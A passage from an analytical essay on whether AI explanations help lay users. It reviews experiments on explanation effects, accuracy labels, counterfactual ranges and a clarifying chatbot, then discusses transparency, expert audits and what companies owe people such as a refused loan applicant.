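If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 44% of the time. Withholding explanations could still be better, but in this experiment the mistakes they caused would have to be about three and a half times as harmful as the ones they prevented. That is possible in medicine, where a dangerous drug does more harm than a second-best one, but the experiment counted all wrong answers equally.

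Khanna and colleagues calculate that explaining only when GPT-4o was more than 85% confident would raise accuracy by 4.4 points, compared with 3.3 for always explaining. They didn't test this policy, and the comparison seems mistaken. GPT-4o was that confident in only 52% of cases, and 4.4 points appears to be the gain in those cases alone. Under the policy, students would see no explanation in the other 48% and gain nothing. But always explaining must have raised accuracy by about 2.1 points in those cases for the overall average gain to be 3.3.

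| | Share of cases | Gain if the AI always explains | Gain if it explains only when confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 85% confident | 52% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Less confident | 48% | 2.1 | 0 |
| All cases | 100% | 3.3 | 2.3 |

On these figures, always explaining is better. The paper's other proposal, to give explanations only to the less competent half of users, has the same problem. That half gained 4.7 points, but this is only about 2.3 points averaged over all users. Explanations did seem to slightly hurt the more competent students who were unsure of their own answers, but the estimates for such small groups are imprecise.

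GPT-4o's confidence also predicted its accuracy poorly. It was right in 74.4% of the confident cases and, by implication, about 72% of the others. A selective policy might work with an AI whose confidence better predicted its accuracy. But if users noticed that explanations came only with confident answers, they might trust those answers even more, just as people read meaning into a missing label. Khanna and colleagues could not observe this, because their students saw explanations either every time or never.

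Other experiments are less favorable to explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 111 medical students in which misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. A trial of that size could have missed a modest benefit. In the skin-disease study that Zewe describes, every kind of AI explanation made non-experts more accurate, but mainly because they deferred to a good model. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, said that the model hurt their performance more when it was wrong than it helped when it was right. Non-experts deferred most when a language model explained the diagnosis, and they found vague explanations more convincing. Physicians did best when they saw only the prediction, without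 an explanation.

These experiments show that explanations can do harm, but their participants were deciding whether to take an AI's advice. Ruth had no such decision to make, because the lender acts on her score whatever she thinks of it. Telling her nothing would spare her a false hope, but it would also stop her from finding out if the lender had recorded her debts wrongly.

### Choosing between AI systems

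Users also have to choose an AI system, which is hard if companies tell them nothing. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, simulated this choice with 330 people. Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a patch of skin was cancerous, a loan application should succeed or a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%.

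Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy in tests. The label was incomplete and could mislead, because it showed high accuracy for all the good systems but also for a third of the bad ones, which had done well in tests despite poor training data. Participants with labels delegated about as often as those without, but they chose better systems. The table converts their earnings into correct answers.

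| Bad systems out of ten | Bad systems among those with a high-accuracy label | Extra correct answers per ten decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three | One of eight | 1.2 |
| Six | Two of six | 0.8 |
| Nine | Three of four | 0.3 (not significant) |

In the worst market, a system with a high-accuracy label had a three-in-four chance of being bad. Participants should have ignored the AI systems there, and the labels did not persuade them to, but those who saw labels did no worse than those who saw none. Another 30 people in that market also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the one good system. They got about three more answers right per ten decisions than people who saw only names, although they delegated to an AI system just 58% of the time.

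This is good evidence that partial information can be better than none, but the conditions were favorable. Participants had to pass a test on the instructions before starting, and they learned after each decision whether it was right. The labels were also honest, whereas a real company can choose which test results to advertise.

Disclosure can help people who never read it, because it gives companies a reason to improve. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which restaurants became more hygienic when customers could see their inspection grades. They also cite research on public report cards for health care, which influenced patients' choices but led some providers to select which patients they treated. An AI company that had to publish its system's accuracy might similarly improve the system or look for an easier test.

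### Redesigns that researchers have tested

Ruth's notice misled her because it gave one change that would have earned her the loan and omitted what had to stay the same. An interval counterfactual gives a range for each factor. Her lender could have written: "We would have approved your application if your repayments were at most 25% of your income, you had no more than two late payments and you had lived at your address for at least 14 months." Ruth could then have seen that she risked another refusal by moving.

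*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested such ranges with 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. Participants saw either no explanation, the importance of each feature, a single set of changes that would alter the AI's estimate, or ranges of changes. Only the group that saw ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. It was also the only group to rely on the AI significantly more often.

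However, none of the explanations made people better at predicting the AI's estimate for another house. Participants saw the AI's estimate with the ranges, so they may have improved by moving closer to its figure without understanding it. The ranges were not significantly better than the other explanations. So it is unclear whether the ranges would prevent misreadings, even though they suit Ruth's case well.

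Correcting people's misreadings directly has produced stronger results. In their interviews about credit limits, Xuan and colleagues first tried giving participants more information, showing them three explanations side by side and then letting them ask a chatbot for others. Neither method reliably corrected mistakes participants had already made. One participant wrongly used a set of curves to rank the factors, then took a second chart's apparent agreement as confirmation.

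The researchers therefore built a chatbot, Explanation Navigator, that first tells users when an explanation can't answer their question. Suppose a user looking at curves that show how her score would change with each factor asks which factor mattered most. The chatbot replies that the curves show the effect of future changes, not how much each factor contributed to her current score. It then shows her a chart that answers her question.

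In September 2026, Xuan and colleagues reported a test of the chatbot with 316 people. Participants practiced on two applicants, then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot's help. Six of the ten questions had no answer in the explanation. The table shows how often participants recognized that these questions had no answer there.

| During practice, participants had | Chart of each factor's contribution | Curves |
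|---|---|---|
| The explanation and a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that also supplied a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. But they had spent over seven minutes with the chatbot and asked it roughly 12 questions. A loan applicant might do this, but someone who sees dozens of ads a day wouldn't do it for each one. Participants still got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, and the experiment did not test whether they made better decisions.

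Easier changes have had mixed results. Khanna and colleagues gave half of their students GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each. Explanations of wrong advice lowered these students' accuracy by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for students who saw a single recommendation. The researchers suspect that a convincing explanation removed the doubt that the probabilities had raised.

Changing when people see the advice may work better. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), who ran the skin-disease study, found that both lay people and physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion first. An app could ask users for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's, although a person who knows nothing about moles may not have one to give.

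A company could also change what it explains. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argues that doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because of whose data it was trained on. A lay user might be told, "This app was trained on few images of moles on dark skin." That helps some users decide whether to see a doctor, though it doesn't explain how the app reached its answer.

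Even good designs need someone to produce them. *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025) asked 124 graduate students to act as developers of a phone app that screens for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Each had about eight hours to write explanations for users such as nurses and patients. Some received a short policy to follow, and others received a detailed one that called for an eighth-grade reading level and evidence that the explanations worked.

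The students mostly used the technical tools well, but the researchers judged most of their explanations ineffective and largely incomprehensible to non-technical readers. The detailed policy led some students to include more information but generally did not improve the quality of their explanations. Naming a purpose in the policy, such as preserving people's dignity, also made little difference.

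This shows that written rules are not enough, but it doesn't show that good explanations are too expensive. The students had received two lectures and a lab session on explaining AI, but no instruction in clinical communication. A company could hire people who write for patients and test their drafts on patients. The result is still a realistic warning about what happens when a company has its engineers write the explanations.

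### Leaving it to experts

In the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill made the influential argument that transparency removes secrecy but may do little to prevent deception. To place their trust well, people need information they can assess, by checking it or by questioning whoever provided it. A mass of material they can't check may make it harder for them to decide whom to trust.

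O'Neill's argument is a good reason not to send Ruth forty bands and their weights, but it doesn't justify sending her nothing, because she needs some information to assess. She could assess a statement that a named auditor had tested the software if she could look up who the auditor was, who had paid for the test and what it found.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made a related criticism in *Seeing without Knowing* (2016). *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) summarizes their argument that the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing with knowing. The ideal also assumes that a system stays the same while people look at it, and it leaves out the power the system may have over them, according to the summary. A TikTok user could read an accurate description of her feed and not understand it, and the feed could change a month later. Even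 if she understood the feed perfectly, she could not make TikTok run it differently.

This criticism applies to experts too, since X's published code includes old parts that no longer run, which could mislead them. Ananny and Crawford recommended examining a whole system, including the people and institutions around it, instead of only the software. Regulators are better placed to do this than lay users, but they would also need more than access to the code.

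Experts can find patterns that no single user could notice, such as a lender that often refuses people a second time because they have moved. A regulator can inspect trade secrets and fine a company that breaks the rules. Lay users may also prefer to leave the technical details to experts. Abba Omar and colleagues report that users tend not to want these details and expect not to understand them. They care more about whether a company uses a model, what data it uses and what outside auditors have found.

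But experts do not always use these advantages. Some of the auditors whom platforms pay under the EU's Digital Services Act accepted weak evidence. CK, the woman who was refused a phone contract, had to sue a second time because the city of Vienna declined to enforce the first decision in her favor.

Experts also depend on lay users to report problems. An auditor testing a lender's software can't tell that its records misstate Ruth's debts, but Ruth could if the lender showed her the figure. Lay people can also collect information that no expert has. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe Turkopticon, a tool for people who did small paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Amazon gave these workers no way to share information about the people who commissioned the tasks. Turkopticon let them warn one another about those who behaved badly, which helped them find better work.

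Experts are therefore more likely to discover that a system treats thousands of people unfairly, while the person affected is more likely to discover a mistake about herself. If companies gave their information only to experts, lay users would gain little protection and lose the chance to find such mistakes.

### What people are owed

The premises so far concern whether information helps people, but one can also argue that companies owe people an explanation whether or not it helps. Abba Omar and colleagues list dignity among the purposes of explanations, meaning that people should understand what is happening to them, have some control over it and be able to take part in society. A lender that hides its reasons because Ruth might misread them decides for her what she can cope with, and she could reasonably object even if she would have misread them.

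Telling users less can also undermine their consent. A patient may agree to let AI examine her scan because she believes a radiologist will check the result. If nobody will, and the hospital doesn't tell her, she hasn't agreed to what will happen. The hospital can't justify its silence by saying that most patients misunderstand AI, because its silence is partly why she misunderstands.

People also need information to contest decisions. Murray-Rust and colleagues call transparency meaningful only if an organization can produce it and if it connects with people's own lives and supports action. Ruth can't dispute a figure she has never seen. A regulator might eventually make the lender more accurate on average, but that would not correct her record or get her the loan.

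These arguments are weaker for professionals who use AI to make decisions about other people. *Critical Engagement*, a philosophical paper on medical AI, observes that arguments for transparency usually concern what doctors owe their patients. It adds a separate reason, that transparency can help practitioners improve their work. Evidence could show that it does not. If explanations led doctors to choose worse treatments, respect for doctors would not justify the harm to patients. But patients would still have a claim to know how their doctors reached a decision.

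A company can also misuse the argument for telling people less, because the company that decides what would confuse its users often has something to hide. If a lender's AI penalized women, as the AI in Chan's experiment did, the lender could withhold the explanation that revealed this by calling it too complicated for applicants, who would have no way to know why it was missing.

### Whether it is enough to make explanations available

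A company might accept that it owes people explanations but publish ones that almost nobody can understand. David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting whom Murray-Rust and colleagues cite, calls this nominal transparency. Transparency is effective only if recipients can understand and use the information. Whether nominal transparency is ever enough depends on why the company owes the explanation.

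A patient has to understand what she is consenting to, and her doctor's understanding can't replace hers, because she is the one agreeing. But she only needs to understand what could change her decision, such as whether a radiologist will check the scan. People consent to anesthesia, for example, without knowing how the drugs work.

Ruth can rely on someone else's understanding to contest a decision. A lawyer or debt adviser could read the lender's detailed account and find the error. Ruth would need to understand only that software had scored her, which facts about her it had used and where she could get help. The rest of the explanation would only need to be available, provided she could find and afford an adviser. Without one, she would have no practical way to use her right to contest the decision.

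Respect also doesn't require that everyone understand an explanation, since a person may reasonably decide not to read it, but it does require more than publishing one. If a lender knows that most applicants form a false belief from its notice, it can't excuse itself by pointing out that every sentence is true. It should try to write a notice that people who make an effort will usually understand. To find out whether it has succeeded, it would have to show the notice to applicants and ask what they would change before applying again, since checking the notice against its software can't show whether applicants understand it.
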